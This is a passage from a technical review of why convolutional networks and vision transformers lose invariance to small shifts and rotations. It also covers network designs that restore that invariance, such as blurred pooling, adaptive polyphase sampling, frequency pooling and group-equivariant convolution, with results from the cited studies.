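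When Islam and colleagues removed the zero padding from VGG16, the correlation on photographs fell from 0.74 to 0.38. This supports the idea that padding is the main source of position information, but it doesn't isolate padding's effect, because the network had been trained with padding and some position information remained. A larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concludes more firmly that zero padding drives networks to encode position and that a lack of padding prevents it. It also finds that position information helps in some tasks and hurts in others, which is plausible, since an object's place in the frame sometimes helps identify it.

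Even the features a classifier uses to choose its label contain information about position. Lee and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on ResNet-50's final output to tell which half of the frame contained an object 125 pixels wide. It was right 99.2% of the time for left or right and 88.9% for top or bottom, compared with the 50% expected from an invariant network. Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the border and the stride, and the white background may have made the zero padding stand out more than it would around a photograph.

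A network could encode position and still give an object the same label wherever it appears, so these results don't prove that borders cause errors. Zhendong Zhang provides more direct evidence. His pooling layer removes high-frequency components exactly, and labels became more stable under shifts when he also replaced the zeros at the border with pixels from the opposite edge.

### Why rotation is different

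Subsampling and borders break an invariance that convolution would otherwise provide. For rotation there is nothing to break, because a convolutional layer isn't equivariant to rotation even with a stride of one and no border. If x is the picture, ψ the filter, R a rotation about the centre and ∗ convolution, then

$$(Rx)*\psi = R\left(x*(R^{-1}\psi)\right)$$

Rotating the picture has the same effect as rotating the filter the other way and then rotating the output. The output is therefore a rotated copy of the original output only if the filter looks the same after rotation, and most useful filters don't. For example, the Sobel filter, a standard vertical edge detector, has the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). On a picture with a black left half (0) and a white right half (1), it gives 4 along the boundary. After a quarter turn the boundary is horizontal, so every row of pixels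 is uniform and the filter gives 0 everywhere.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested the Sobel filter on all 65,536 possible 4×4 pictures with two pixel values. They measured how well the output for a picture and the output for its rotated copy determine each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Sobel filter scored 0.195 for rotations of 90 and 270 degrees and 1 for 180 degrees. The Laplacian, a filter with the same weights in all four directions, scored 1 at every angle.

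The Sobel filter scores 1 at 180 degrees because a half turn only flips the sign of its response. In a network, however, a ReLU usually follows the filter and removes even this limited regularity. An edge that gave 4 before the half turn gives −4 after it, which the ReLU sets to 0.

*Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) describes how a network can compensate for its lack of built-in rotation invariance by learning separate filters for horizontal and vertical lines. A rotated object then activates different filters, and the predicted label stays the same only if the later layers treat those filters alike, which the architecture does not ensure.

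Applying every filter in all four orientations solves this problem for quarter turns, but subsampling can break the solution. Suppose a max-pooling layer with a window of two and a stride of two processes a map five pixels wide. It starts at the top left corner and never reaches the last row and column. After a quarter turn, it omits a different set of pixels. Edixhoven and colleagues prove that a layer with window size k and stride s is exactly equivariant to quarter turns only if

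$$(i-k)\bmod s=0$$

where i is the width of the input. They built a small network with four-way filters, a window of 3 and a stride of 2, and trained it to tell a picture from its rotated copy, which should be impossible for an invariant network. With a 32-pixel picture it succeeded perfectly, and with a 33-pixel picture it failed, as the formula predicts. The standard ImageNet width of 224 fails the test at the first layer of a ResNet, which has a window of 7 and a stride of 2, because 217 is odd.

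Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees map the pixel grid onto itself. *REViT* (2026) illustrates this with a 90-degree rotation, which only rearranges the pixels, and a 45-degree rotation, which places them between grid points and so requires interpolation. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) notes that interpolation error vanishes for whole-pixel shifts and rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, but not in general. Of the 31 angles in the usual grid search, only 0 degrees avoids interpolation.

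Interpolation also blurs a picture less evenly for rotations than for shifts. A half-pixel shift blurs the whole picture equally. In a 5-degree rotation, the vertical reading position in the original picture drifts by 0.087 pixels for each step along a row, so it moves by a whole pixel about every 11.5 steps. If the picture has alternating black and white rows, the rotated copy is sharp where the reading position falls on a whole pixel and grey halfway between. Even a network that is perfectly equivariant in theory would therefore receive a picture with bands of blur that the original lacked.

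The empty corners of a rotated picture also distinguish it from an unrotated one. Edixhoven and colleagues found that artefacts in these corners lowered accuracy further, so they blacked out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, in both training and test pictures. This removes the artefacts, along with about a fifth of the picture.

Small rotations may cause errors partly because they act like shifts. A 2-degree turn moves a pixel 100 places from the centre by about 3.5 pixels, but within a 3×3 patch it moves the pixels by at most 0.05 relative to the middle one. For an early layer, the rotation is therefore almost the same as a different shift in each part of the picture. Azulay and Weiss extend their proof to such cases, showing that the pooled sum of a shiftable map stays the same if each feature and the pixels it depends on move together. Ordinary networks don't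 have shiftable maps, so subsampling should make them more sensitive to small rotations as well as shifts. The change of orientation matters more in deeper layers, which combine information from large parts of the picture. Testing the subsampling-free CIFAR-10 network on rotated pictures would help separate the effects of subsampling and orientation, but Azulay and Weiss report only its response to shifts.

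## Network designs that restore invariance

A convolutional network loses its invariance to shifts through its strides, the ReLUs that come after them and the image border. Designers have changed each of these parts, and the resulting networks differ mainly in which shifts they are guaranteed to be invariant to. Some designs only make errors less frequent, some are exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, and one kind is also exactly invariant to fractional shifts. Rotation needs a separate construction because a convolution has no rotation invariance to restore.

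### Blurred pooling

Zhang keeps max-pooling but inserts a blur between its two steps:

1. Take the maximum of every window, moving one position at a time.
2. Blur the result with a small fixed filter.
3. Keep every second value.

The table shows this for the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 from the earlier max-pooling example, using a blur with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

| | Original row | Row shifted by one |
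|---|---|---|
| Maximum at every position | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Every second value, no blur | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| After the blur | 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 | 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 |
| Every second value, with blur | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

With the blur, both shortened rows average 0.75. Their individual values still differ, so a later ReLU can undo the benefit, and blurring does not guarantee that the final label will stay the same.

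The same change works for a convolution with a stride of two. The layer runs at every position, followed by the ReLU, then the blur and subsampling. This adds more computation than it does for max-pooling, because the convolution now processes four times as many positions. Zhang therefore blurred every stride except the first strided convolution in his ImageNet versions of ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet. For a VGG network that downsamples only by max-pooling, the widest blur added 12.3% to the running time on CIFAR-10.

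The table shows the results on ImageNet for a blur five positions wide. Consistency follows Zhang's definition, which compares two randomly shifted copies of each picture.

| Network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, blurred | Consistency, standard | Consistency, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 | 56.6 | 78.2 | 82.5 |
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7 | 71.4 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
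| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 77.9 | 89.8 | 91.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 | 72.5 | 86.5 | 87.8 |

Adding the blur to ResNet-50 improves its consistency more than doubling its depth to 101 layers does. Accuracy doesn't fall for any of the networks, which is surprising because blurring discards information. Zhang attributes this to the blur acting as a regulariser, a constraint that helps a network generalise.

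Blurring helps more when a network hasn't trained on shifted images. On CIFAR-10, a blur seven positions wide raised the consistency of a VGG network trained without them from 88.1% to 98.1%, and its accuracy on randomly shifted images from 87.4% to 93.0%. Zhang also tested the networks against an attacker who chose the worst cyclic shift. The blurred network trained without shifted images withstood this attack better than the standard network trained with them.

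Blurring before taking the maximum, instead of after, slightly lowered both accuracy and consistency. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of the five-wide blur, accuracy held but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. The training loss rewards correct labels but does not directly reward stability, so it did not push the weights to keep the blur strong.

Blurring also helps a little with rotation. Zhang tested ResNet-50 on short clips in which a photograph rotates slightly from frame to frame. The predicted label changed between consecutive frames 6.8% of the time for the standard network and 5.7% for the network with blurring. In clips with small shifts, the rate fell from 4.9% to 3.8%. The blur isn't designed for rotation, so this result supports the idea that a small rotation affects early layers much like small shifts that vary across the image. These are average rates over fixed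 clips, so they are weak evidence about performance at the worst angle.

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred ImageNet networks with their own protocols and found only a modest improvement. When they shrank a picture and placed it in a larger frame, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. The fairest comparison is probably with the standard PyTorch networks, which changed their labels for 18% to 20% of pictures in a black frame. The blurred networks' stability also still depended on their training data. With the crop protocol, they were stable on pictures that resembled the training photographs but changed their labels for up to 20% of the least typical ones.

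### Averaging over all positions

Another weakness of VGG16 is that it ends in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* replaces these layers with global average pooling and trains only the new layers, on 160 ImageNet classes. The Final version averages the last feature maps and adds a single layer, so it trains 82,080 weights instead of 5.2 million. The Multi version also averages the feature maps after earlier pooling layers.

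Over shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction, mean accuracy was 64% for the original ending, 66.4% for Final and 63.6% for Multi. Multi had the lowest accuracy but also the smallest average loss away from the centre, at 0.05, compared with 0.06 for Final and 0.09 for the original. A third version added the same averages but kept a layer with separate weights for each position, and its loss stayed at 0.09, so the reduction comes from removing those weights.

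According to the paper, the fully connected layers are the primary source of sensitivity to position. That may be right for VGG16, but ResNet-50 already ends in global average pooling and still changes its label for 13.5% of pictures under the worst one-pixel crop shift. The test also somewhat favours the new networks because, to avoid black borders, it tiles the picture into a mosaic and moves a window over the mosaic, which is a cyclic shift if the tiles are plain copies.

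Rotation is a useful control because averaging over positions does not correct for the different filters that a rotated object activates. As the angle rose from 0 to 20 degrees, all versions lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the angle.

### Removing the stride

A network with stride one throughout, cyclic padding and global average pooling at the end is exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, by the proof for stride one. Designers can remove the strides from an existing network without changing its weights by using dilated convolutions, which space out each filter's weights. When they remove a stride of two, the later filters read every second position, so they combine the same values as before.

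Azulay and Weiss prove that this gives the original outputs at the positions the strided network would have kept. The positions in between hold the outputs for the other possible sampling grids, so the global average over the dense map is the mean of the original network's pooled features over all possible grids. The network is invariant because this mean covers every shift that could change the result.

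According to Zhang, this takes 4, 16, 64 and 256 times as much computation in the second to fifth blocks of layers of a VGG network on 32×32 images. Running the strided network separately on every shift would take 1,024 times as long. The guarantee also covers only whole-pixel shifts.

### Choosing the grid from the content

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, get the same guarantee without keeping every position. A stride of two can sample a map on four different grids, which combine even or odd rows with even or odd columns. Ordinary networks always use the same grid. Adaptive polyphase sampling chooses one for each picture:

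1. Split the map into the four smaller maps that the grids produce, keeping all channels together.
2. Compute the L2 norm of each smaller map.
3. Keep the one with the largest norm.

In the max-pooling example, the row 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 splits into 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1. Their squared norms are 2 and 4, so the layer keeps 1 1 1 1. The shifted row 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 splits into the same two pieces in the opposite order, and the layer again keeps 1 1 1 1.

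The guarantee holds because a cyclic shift can only change which grid each smaller map belongs to and move the map's values by whole positions. Neither affects the norm, so the layer keeps the same map, up to a whole-position shift. The next convolution and ReLU preserve that shift, so the same argument applies at the next stride. Global average pooling then removes the remaining shift.

In a ResNet, each skip connection must use the same grid as the layers it bypasses, so each strided layer passes its chosen grid to the skip connection. Chaman and Dokmanić also tested other rules, such as keeping the map with the largest single value or the smallest norm. All gave perfect consistency and accuracies between 93.9% and 94.1% on CIFAR-10. Any rule works if it depends only on the set of smaller maps, not their order.

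The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 trained without shifted images, using a blur five positions wide. The first four rows use cyclic padding. The last uses zero padding and shifts made by cropping a zero-padded image.

| | Standard | Blurred | Adaptive | Adaptive and blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 92.0 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 consistency | 90.9 | 98.2 | 100 | 100 |
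| ImageNet accuracy | 64.9 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| ImageNet consistency | 80.4 | 87.9 | 100 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10 consistency, cropped shifts | 90.8 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 96.3 |

If a classifier is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, no shift changes its predicted label, so its worst-case accuracy under these shifts equals its clean accuracy. The adaptive ImageNet network therefore keeps its 67.1% accuracy against an attacker who can choose any of 50,176 cyclic shifts.

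The adaptive network is also 100% consistent before training, when its weights are random, so its invariance doesn't depend on the data. Chaman and Dokmanić tested this on upside-down CIFAR-10 images. Consistency fell from 98.2% to 89.2% for the blurred network and from 97.8% to 84.9% for a standard network trained on shifted images. The adaptive network stayed at 100%, although its accuracy on these images was only 44.8%.

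Accuracy rose by about 2 points on both datasets in these results, although Azulay and Weiss warn that guaranteed invariance could reduce it where photographers tend to centre their subjects, because position is then informative. Most of that gain disappears when the standard network also trains on shifted pictures. In that comparison, on CIFAR-10, a version with a small blur was 0.3 points more accurate with ResNet-18 and 0.4 points less accurate with ResNet-50. Consistency still improved from about 98% to 100%.

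The guarantee has some technical conditions:

- **Ties:** two smaller maps can have the same norm, and the choice then depends on their order. This happened for 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet pictures with the five-wide blur, which is why the table has 99.98%.
- **Odd sizes:** a cyclic shift doesn't map the grids onto one another if the map has an odd width. Consistency was 98.1% on CIFAR-10 pictures cut to 30×30 pixels, which become 15 positions wide after one stride.
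- **Padding:** every convolution must pad cyclically.

Adaptive sampling adds no weights, but computing the norms takes time. It increased the time ResNet-18 took to process one 224×224 image from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds. A later variant learns to choose the grid. Shifman and Weiss list its ImageNet accuracy with ResNet-18 as 69.1%, compared with 67.6% for adaptive sampling, but they copied both numbers from the original papers, whose training may have differed.

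Adaptive sampling makes aliasing the same for every whole-pixel shift but doesn't remove it. A half-pixel shift replaces each pixel with a mixture of its neighbours, so the four smaller maps have new contents and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Frequency pooling

To cover fractional shifts, a layer has to remove the fine detail that it can't represent after subsampling. Zhendong Zhang does this exactly with frequency pooling:

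1. Convert the map into a sum of waves with the discrete Fourier transform.
2. Discard every wave too fast for the smaller map.
3. Convert the remaining waves back into a map of the smaller size.

The proof of equivariance uses the fact that shifting a row doesn't mix its waves. If x̂ₖ is the strength and phase of the wave that completes k cycles over a row of n positions, a cyclic shift by t positions changes it to

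$$\hat{x}_k\,e^{-2\pi i k t/n}$$

A shift changes only the phase of each wave, so removing the high-frequency waves before or after the shift gives the same result. The formula also works when the shift t isn't a whole number. Zhendong Zhang's definition of equivariance requires upsampling, which he does by adding the missing waves back with zero amplitude.

Zhendong Zhang proves the guarantee for a single pooling layer with any equivariant layers before it, and shows that it fails when a network has two or more pooling layers. This is again because ReLUs don't preserve the half-position shifts that arise after the first pooling layer.

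If the smaller map has an even width, the highest-frequency wave that remains has no mirror image, so the result contains imaginary numbers. Setting this wave to zero restores the guarantee but loses information, so Zhendong Zhang doesn't do this in his classifiers and accepts a small error.

In his experiments with ordinary zero padding, frequency pooling was about as good as blurring. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with diagonal shifts of up to 63 pixels, ResNet-50 had a consistency of 80.2% with its original layers, 82.3% with blurring and 82.6% with frequency pooling. Accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.1% with either change. With cyclic padding, frequency pooling had a consistency of 91.0%, compared with 87.8% for blurring, and on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 it had 84.3%, compared with 65.7%. Errors from the zero-padded border had apparently hidden most of the benefit.

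The fast Fourier transform was slower than expected in PyTorch, so Zhendong Zhang computes the pooling by matrix multiplication. This is slower than max or average pooling but faster than a convolution with many channels.

### Alias-free networks

Frequency pooling leaves the ReLU as the remaining problem, because the sharp corners it creates contain waves of arbitrarily high frequency. A polynomial creates only a limited number of new ones. Squaring a wave, for example, gives a constant and a single wave of twice the frequency:

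$$\cos^2 a = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2a$$

A polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d, so a network can make room for the new waves before they appear:

1. Interpolate the map onto a finer grid. The grid must be at least (d + 1)/2 times as fine, or 1.5 times for squares.
2. Apply the polynomial to every value.
3. Remove all waves too fast for the original grid.
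4. Return to the original grid.

Every step of the activation commutes with every cyclic shift, including fractional ones. A network built from such activations, cyclic convolutions and exact frequency filtering before each stride is therefore equivariant throughout, and global average pooling makes its output invariant. These activations take more computation, because a grid twice as fine in both directions has four times as many values.

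Chaman and Dokmanić suggest that polynomials might work even without the finer grid. They state that if the filtering before the stride is ideal, raising the values to any whole power keeps their sum the same under a shift. This is true for squares but not for cubes. In the earlier example of a single 1 and its copy shifted by half a position, the squares add up to 1 in both rows, but the cubes add up to 1 for the original and 0.5 for the copy. Cubing creates waves that complete one cycle per position. These waves have the same value at every sampled point, so they change the sum. The finer grid prevents this. Squares also need the finer grid in a network with several layers, because later layers use the individual values as well as their sum.

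In 2023, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry built a version of ConvNeXt-Tiny with polynomial activations, aiming for invariance to fractional shifts. Shifman and Weiss list its consistency under whole-pixel cyclic shifts as 100% and its ImageNet accuracy as 82.1%, a figure from the network's own paper, measured on the full validation set. On their own sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they measured an accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 78.3% for the standard ConvNeXt-Tiny. They don't explain the 7-point gap between the two results for the modified network, which is too large to be chance. The comparison on the same pictures suggests that the invariance reduces accuracy somewhat, but a sample of 1,000 is too small to measure the 3.4-point difference precisely.

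### What happens under crop shifts

None of these guarantees covers crop shifts, but cyclic invariance still helps with them. A one-pixel crop shift is the same as a one-pixel cyclic shift followed by replacing one column of the picture. If a network is invariant to cyclic shifts, only the new column can change its output. In a 224×224 picture, that column is 0.4% of the pixels. A shift of nine pixels both across and down replaces 7.9% of them.

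The table compares the alias-free network with the standard ConvNeXt-Tiny in Shifman and Weiss's experiments. Each figure is the percentage of pictures whose output stayed the same under the worst crop shift up to the given size.

| | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 89.8 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 75.2 |
| Label, alias-free | 97.3 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 87.7 |
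| Nearest neighbour, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 59.2 | 37.5 | 29.1 | 21.2 |
| Nearest neighbour, alias-free | 89.8 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 55.0 |

For one-pixel shifts, the alias-free network's failure rate is about a quarter of the standard network's on either measure. For nine-pixel shifts, its label changes half as often as the standard network's. A design can therefore keep much of its benefit after losing its formal guarantee, but the benefit shrinks as larger shifts replace more of the picture.

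These measurements don't show whether this makes the network more accurate than the standard one against an attacker who can shift the crop by one pixel. At most 2.7% of the pictures can go from right to wrong, so the network's worst-case accuracy must be between 72.2% and 74.9%. The same calculation for the standard network gives a range of 68.1% to 78.3%, so either network could be more accurate.

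Adaptive sampling also stops being perfectly consistent when shifts change the pixels at the image's edge. With zero padding and shifts made by cropping, its consistency on CIFAR-10 was between 92.5% and 95.2% for four ResNets, and adding a blur raised it to as much as 96.3%. For ResNet-20, blurring alone did better than adaptive sampling alone (93.5% against 92.5%). Chaman and Dokmanić attribute the imperfect consistency to the border effects described earlier. Adding a wide enough margin of zeros around the image would prevent these effects but take more memory and computation.

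### Rotation-equivariant convolution

Cohen and Welling introduced group-equivariant convolutional networks in 2016. A group is a set of transformations that includes the result of doing any two of them in a row, and a transformation that undoes each one. The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. For this group, the network applies every filter in all four orientations and keeps track of which orientation produced each response.

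If R is a quarter turn, x the picture and ψ a filter, the first layer computes four maps:

$$F_k = x * (R^k\psi),\qquad k=0,1,2,3$$

By the earlier formula for rotated pictures, the layer computes this for the turned picture:

$$(Rx)*(R^k\psi)=R\left(x*(R^{k-1}\psi)\right)=R\,F_{k-1}$$

When the image is rotated by a quarter turn, each feature map rotates with it and moves to the next orientation. For example, a Sobel filter applied in four orientations gives the responses 4, 0, −4 and 0 along a vertical edge, and 0, 4, 0 and −4 after the turn. The largest response is 4 both times, whereas the response of the first orientation alone drops from 4 to 0.

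A second layer has to preserve this pattern, so each of its filters has four parts, φ₀ to φ₃, one for each orientation of its input:

$$G_k=\sum_{j=0}^{3}F_j*(R^k\varphi_{j-k})$$

The index j − k wraps around, so −1 means 3. When every Fⱼ rotates and moves to the next orientation, every Gₖ does too. ReLUs preserve this property because they act on each value separately. At the end, the network pools over positions and orientations, so its output is the same for all four rotations of the image.

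With n orientations and the same number of filters, later layers need n² times as many multiplications and n times as many weights. If designers instead use 1/n as many filters, the total number of maps stays fixed, computation stays about the same, and the number of weights falls to 1/n of the original. Having fewer weights makes these designs attractive for small datasets.

However, exact invariance to quarter turns does not guarantee robustness to rotations in the usual attack range of ±30 degrees. It implies, for example, that the output at 10 degrees equals the output at 100 degrees, but no two angles in the range are 90 degrees apart, so the network's output can still vary freely within it.

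Adding more orientations helps gradually. With eight, the output at −30 degrees must equal the output at 15 degrees, so a 45-degree window, rather than a 60-degree one, covers every result the attacker can get. The table gives the width of this window for different numbers of orientations. The last column gives the lowest value that a smooth edge detector's strongest response can reach as the edge turns, if the response follows the cosine of the angle between edge and filter.

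| Orientations | Step (degrees) | Distinct angles left in a 60-degree range (degrees) | Lowest response, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 60 | 71 |
| 8 | 45 | 45 | 92 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 98 |
| 32 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 99.5 |

The last column is more encouraging, because it applies to every angle between the steps. A single filter's response can fall to zero, but with eight orientations the strongest response never falls by more than 8%. The label can still change, because small changes can add up over many layers. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they leave out interpolation error and because even quarter turns are exact only if the strides fit the width of the feature maps.

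Steerable filters avoid the discrete steps. For the smooth edge detector, the responses r₀ and r₉₀ at 0 and 90 degrees determine the response at every angle θ:

$$r_\theta = r_0\cos\theta + r_{90}\sin\theta$$

Let r₀ and r₉₀ be the responses to an edge of two steerable filters oriented 90° apart. Rotating the edge changes r₀ and r₉₀ but not the length √(r₀² + r₉₀²), so a network that applies its activations to this length can in principle be equivariant to rotation by any angle. Applying a ReLU to r₀ and r₉₀ separately would break this equivariance. On real images, interpolation error remains.

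No choice of filters can make a network exactly invariant to small rotations of every picture without making it invariant to all rotations. If turning any picture by up to 30 degrees never changes its label, then six 30-degree turns in a row, which add up to 180 degrees, don't change it either, and the network must give a 6 and a 9 the same label. A network that reads digits can therefore have only partial invariance to rotation, which covers upright and slightly tilted digits but stops before they turn into other digits.

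## Vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

A vision transformer (ViT) has much less built-in equivariance than a convolutional network, yet ViTs now rival or beat convolutional networks on ImageNet. Their sensitivity to small movements depends on their architecture, size and training data, and most comparisons change several of these at once.

### How a transformer reads a picture

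The plain ViT processes a 224×224 colour picture as follows:

1. Cut the picture into a 14×14 grid of patches, each 16×16 pixels.
2. Multiply the 768 numbers in each patch (256 pixels in three colours) by a learned matrix. The result is a list of numbers called a token.
3. Add a position code to each token. This is another learned list of numbers, different for each of the 196 places in the grid.
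4. Add one extra token, the class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information for the final decision.
5. Pass the tokens through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each token to a standard size, comes before both steps.
6. Compute the label from the class token.

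The attention layer computes three lists from each token, called its query, key and value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of every token, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by replacing each score s with eˢ and dividing by the total. The update is the weighted average of the values:

$$\text{SA}(X)=\text{softmax}\left(QK^\top/\sqrt{d}\right)V$$

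X holds one token per row. Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. Each entry of QKᵀ compares two places in the image.

### Where the invariance breaks

A vision transformer first splits the image into 16×16 patches and multiplies each patch by a learned matrix, which is equivalent to a convolution with a 16×16 filter and a stride of 16. A one-pixel shift changes which pixels fall in each patch, and the matrix has separate weights for each pixel position, so all 196 tokens of a 224×224 image can change. A cyclic shift moves the tokens around the grid without changing their values only if it is a multiple of 16 pixels in both directions, which is true of one shift in 256.

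Even then, the position codes break the invariance, because they stay in place when the tokens move. A patch showing a wheel gets one code before the shift and another after it. The architecture of a plain ViT therefore doesn't guarantee the same output after any nonzero shift. Removing the codes would fix this, but the network would then ignore the order of the patches and give a shuffled picture the same label as the original.

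Some transformers use relative position codes instead, which depend on the distance between two tokens. These codes stay the same when the image shifts by a whole patch, except where tokens wrap around the edge. In a row of four tokens numbered 0 to 3, the distance from token 3 to token 0 is −3. After a cyclic shift by one place, these tokens are at places 0 and 1, so the distance is 1. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) solve this by measuring distances around a circle, where −3 and 1 are the same for a row of four.

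*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* lists attention and normalisation as shift-equivariant, while Michaeli and Soudry list both as breaking shift equivariance. The lists differ because the first paper considers shifts by whole tokens, which only reorder the rows of X, while the second also considers fractional shifts. Fractional shifts are the common case in an ordinary ViT, since shifting the image by one pixel moves its content by a sixteenth of a token.

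The next table shows how softmax breaks equivariance. In its example, the class token's scores against four patches and the values of those patches are samples of a smooth wave, and the image then shifts by half a patch.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, 0, −3, 0 | 2.1, 2.1, −2.1, −2.1 |
| Values | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.7, 0.7, −0.7, −0.7 |
| Output of softmax attention | 0.91 | 0.69 |
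| Sum of scores times values | 6 | 6 |

Before the shift, softmax puts 91% of the weight on one patch. Afterwards it splits nearly all the weight between two patches with lower values. The plain sum of products doesn't change, and the alias-free transformer described below is based on this.

Layer normalisation does not preserve the midpoint between two tokens, because it divides each token by a different number. For example, it turns the tokens (5, 1) and (1, 3) into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose midpoint is (0, 0), but it turns the midpoint of the original tokens, (3, 2), into (1, −1). The small network in each transformer block has the same problem as the ReLUs of a convolutional network.

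### How trained networks compare

Shifman and Weiss tested several networks with crop shifts on the same kind of 1,000-picture ImageNet sample as before. They included two networks that represent the idea that very large training sets make a network robust. OpenCLIP learned from about two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. They also tested a small (T) and a large (L) version of the convolutional network ConvNeXt. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose label, or nearest neighbour, stayed the same under the worst shift of up to one or nine pixels.

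| Network | Accuracy | Label, 1 pixel | Label, 9 pixels | Neighbour, 1 pixel | Neighbour, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 76.3* | – | – | 37.2 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 86.5 | 69.8 | 46.3 | 10.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3* | 85.4 | 65.3 | 57.0 | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 | 89.8 | 75.2 | 59.2 | 21.2 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 93.5 | 84.2 | 62.4 | 26.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 29.1 |

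Starred accuracies come from comparing each picture's representation with those of labelled pictures, while the others come from a trained linear classifier, so the two aren't directly comparable.

The plain ViT has the least stable representation, about 9 points behind ResNet-50 under a one-pixel shift. This supports Michaeli and Soudry's claim that ViTs are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks, but DINOv2, also a ViT, is far more stable than ResNet-50. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L are about equally stable, since a 3-point gap on 1,000 pictures could be chance. Neither family is consistently more stable, and stability tends to increase with accuracy.

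OpenCLIP is the exception. Its label changes about as often as ResNet-50's, but its representation is clearly more stable. The labelling method may explain part of this, because a weaker classifier leaves more pictures close to a class boundary, where a small change in the representation can change the label.

DINOv2 changes its label for 6.5% of the pictures under the worst one-pixel shift, so its worst-case accuracy is at least 77.6%, slightly above ResNet-50's accuracy without any attack. Despite this improvement, its output for a single picture can still be unstable. In one example, its probability for "golf ball" changed drastically as the crop window slid sideways by a few pixels, although the ball stayed fully visible.

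### Architecture, training and size

A table of already trained networks can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, trained different architectures on the same data with the same augmentation (random changes to the training images). The networks had 11 to 18 million weights and included a ResNet-18, a vision transformer called CaiT, and ResMLP, which has neither convolutions nor attention.

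Gunasekar placed each 32×32 CIFAR picture in the middle of a 48×48 frame of uniform colour and enlarged the result to 224×224. At test time the picture could move up to 8 pixels in each direction within the frame without losing any content, which gives 289 positions. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for pictures in the middle of the frame.

| Augmentation in training | ResNet-18 | CaiT | ResMLP |
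|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 77.6 | 80.0 |
| Flips and shifts of up to 4 pixels | 96.1 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Strong augmentation without shifts | 96.4 | 95.1 | 91.9 |
| Strong augmentation with shifts | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 |

Without augmentation, shifting the images cut the ResNet's accuracy from 90.9% to 81.8% at the worst position, while other architectures lost as much as 30% to 50%. With strong augmentation that included shifts, CaiT matched the ResNet's accuracy and kept it at every position, although no training image had been shifted by more than 4 pixels. ResMLP improved greatly but still lost accuracy at the largest shifts.

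In the third row of the table, strong augmentation without shifts raised CaiT's accuracy by 17 points but did little for its robustness to shifts. Transformers therefore seem to need shifted images in training to learn this robustness, while convolution provides some of it from the start.

Batch normalisation also affected accuracy, because it rescales features using averages collected during training, and these no longer fit when all the test pictures have moved. Replacing it in the ResNet-18 raised accuracy at the worst position from 81.8% to 88.0% without any augmentation.

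Two features of the experiment make CaiT's success less conclusive than it looks. Gunasekar measured average accuracy at each position, which can stay constant while predictions change from right to wrong on some images and from wrong to right on others. One CIFAR pixel also covers about 4.7 pixels of the enlarged image, so the experiment did not test shifts as small as the one-pixel shifts of Shifman and Weiss.

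*Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) concludes that ViTs and convolutional networks are comparably robust to translation. It moved the crop window by the same amount for every picture, from 0 to 16 pixels both across and down, and accuracy fell only slightly for both kinds of model. This supports the conclusion for random camera movement, but not for an attacker who chooses a different shift for each picture, because the test measures average rather than worst-case accuracy.

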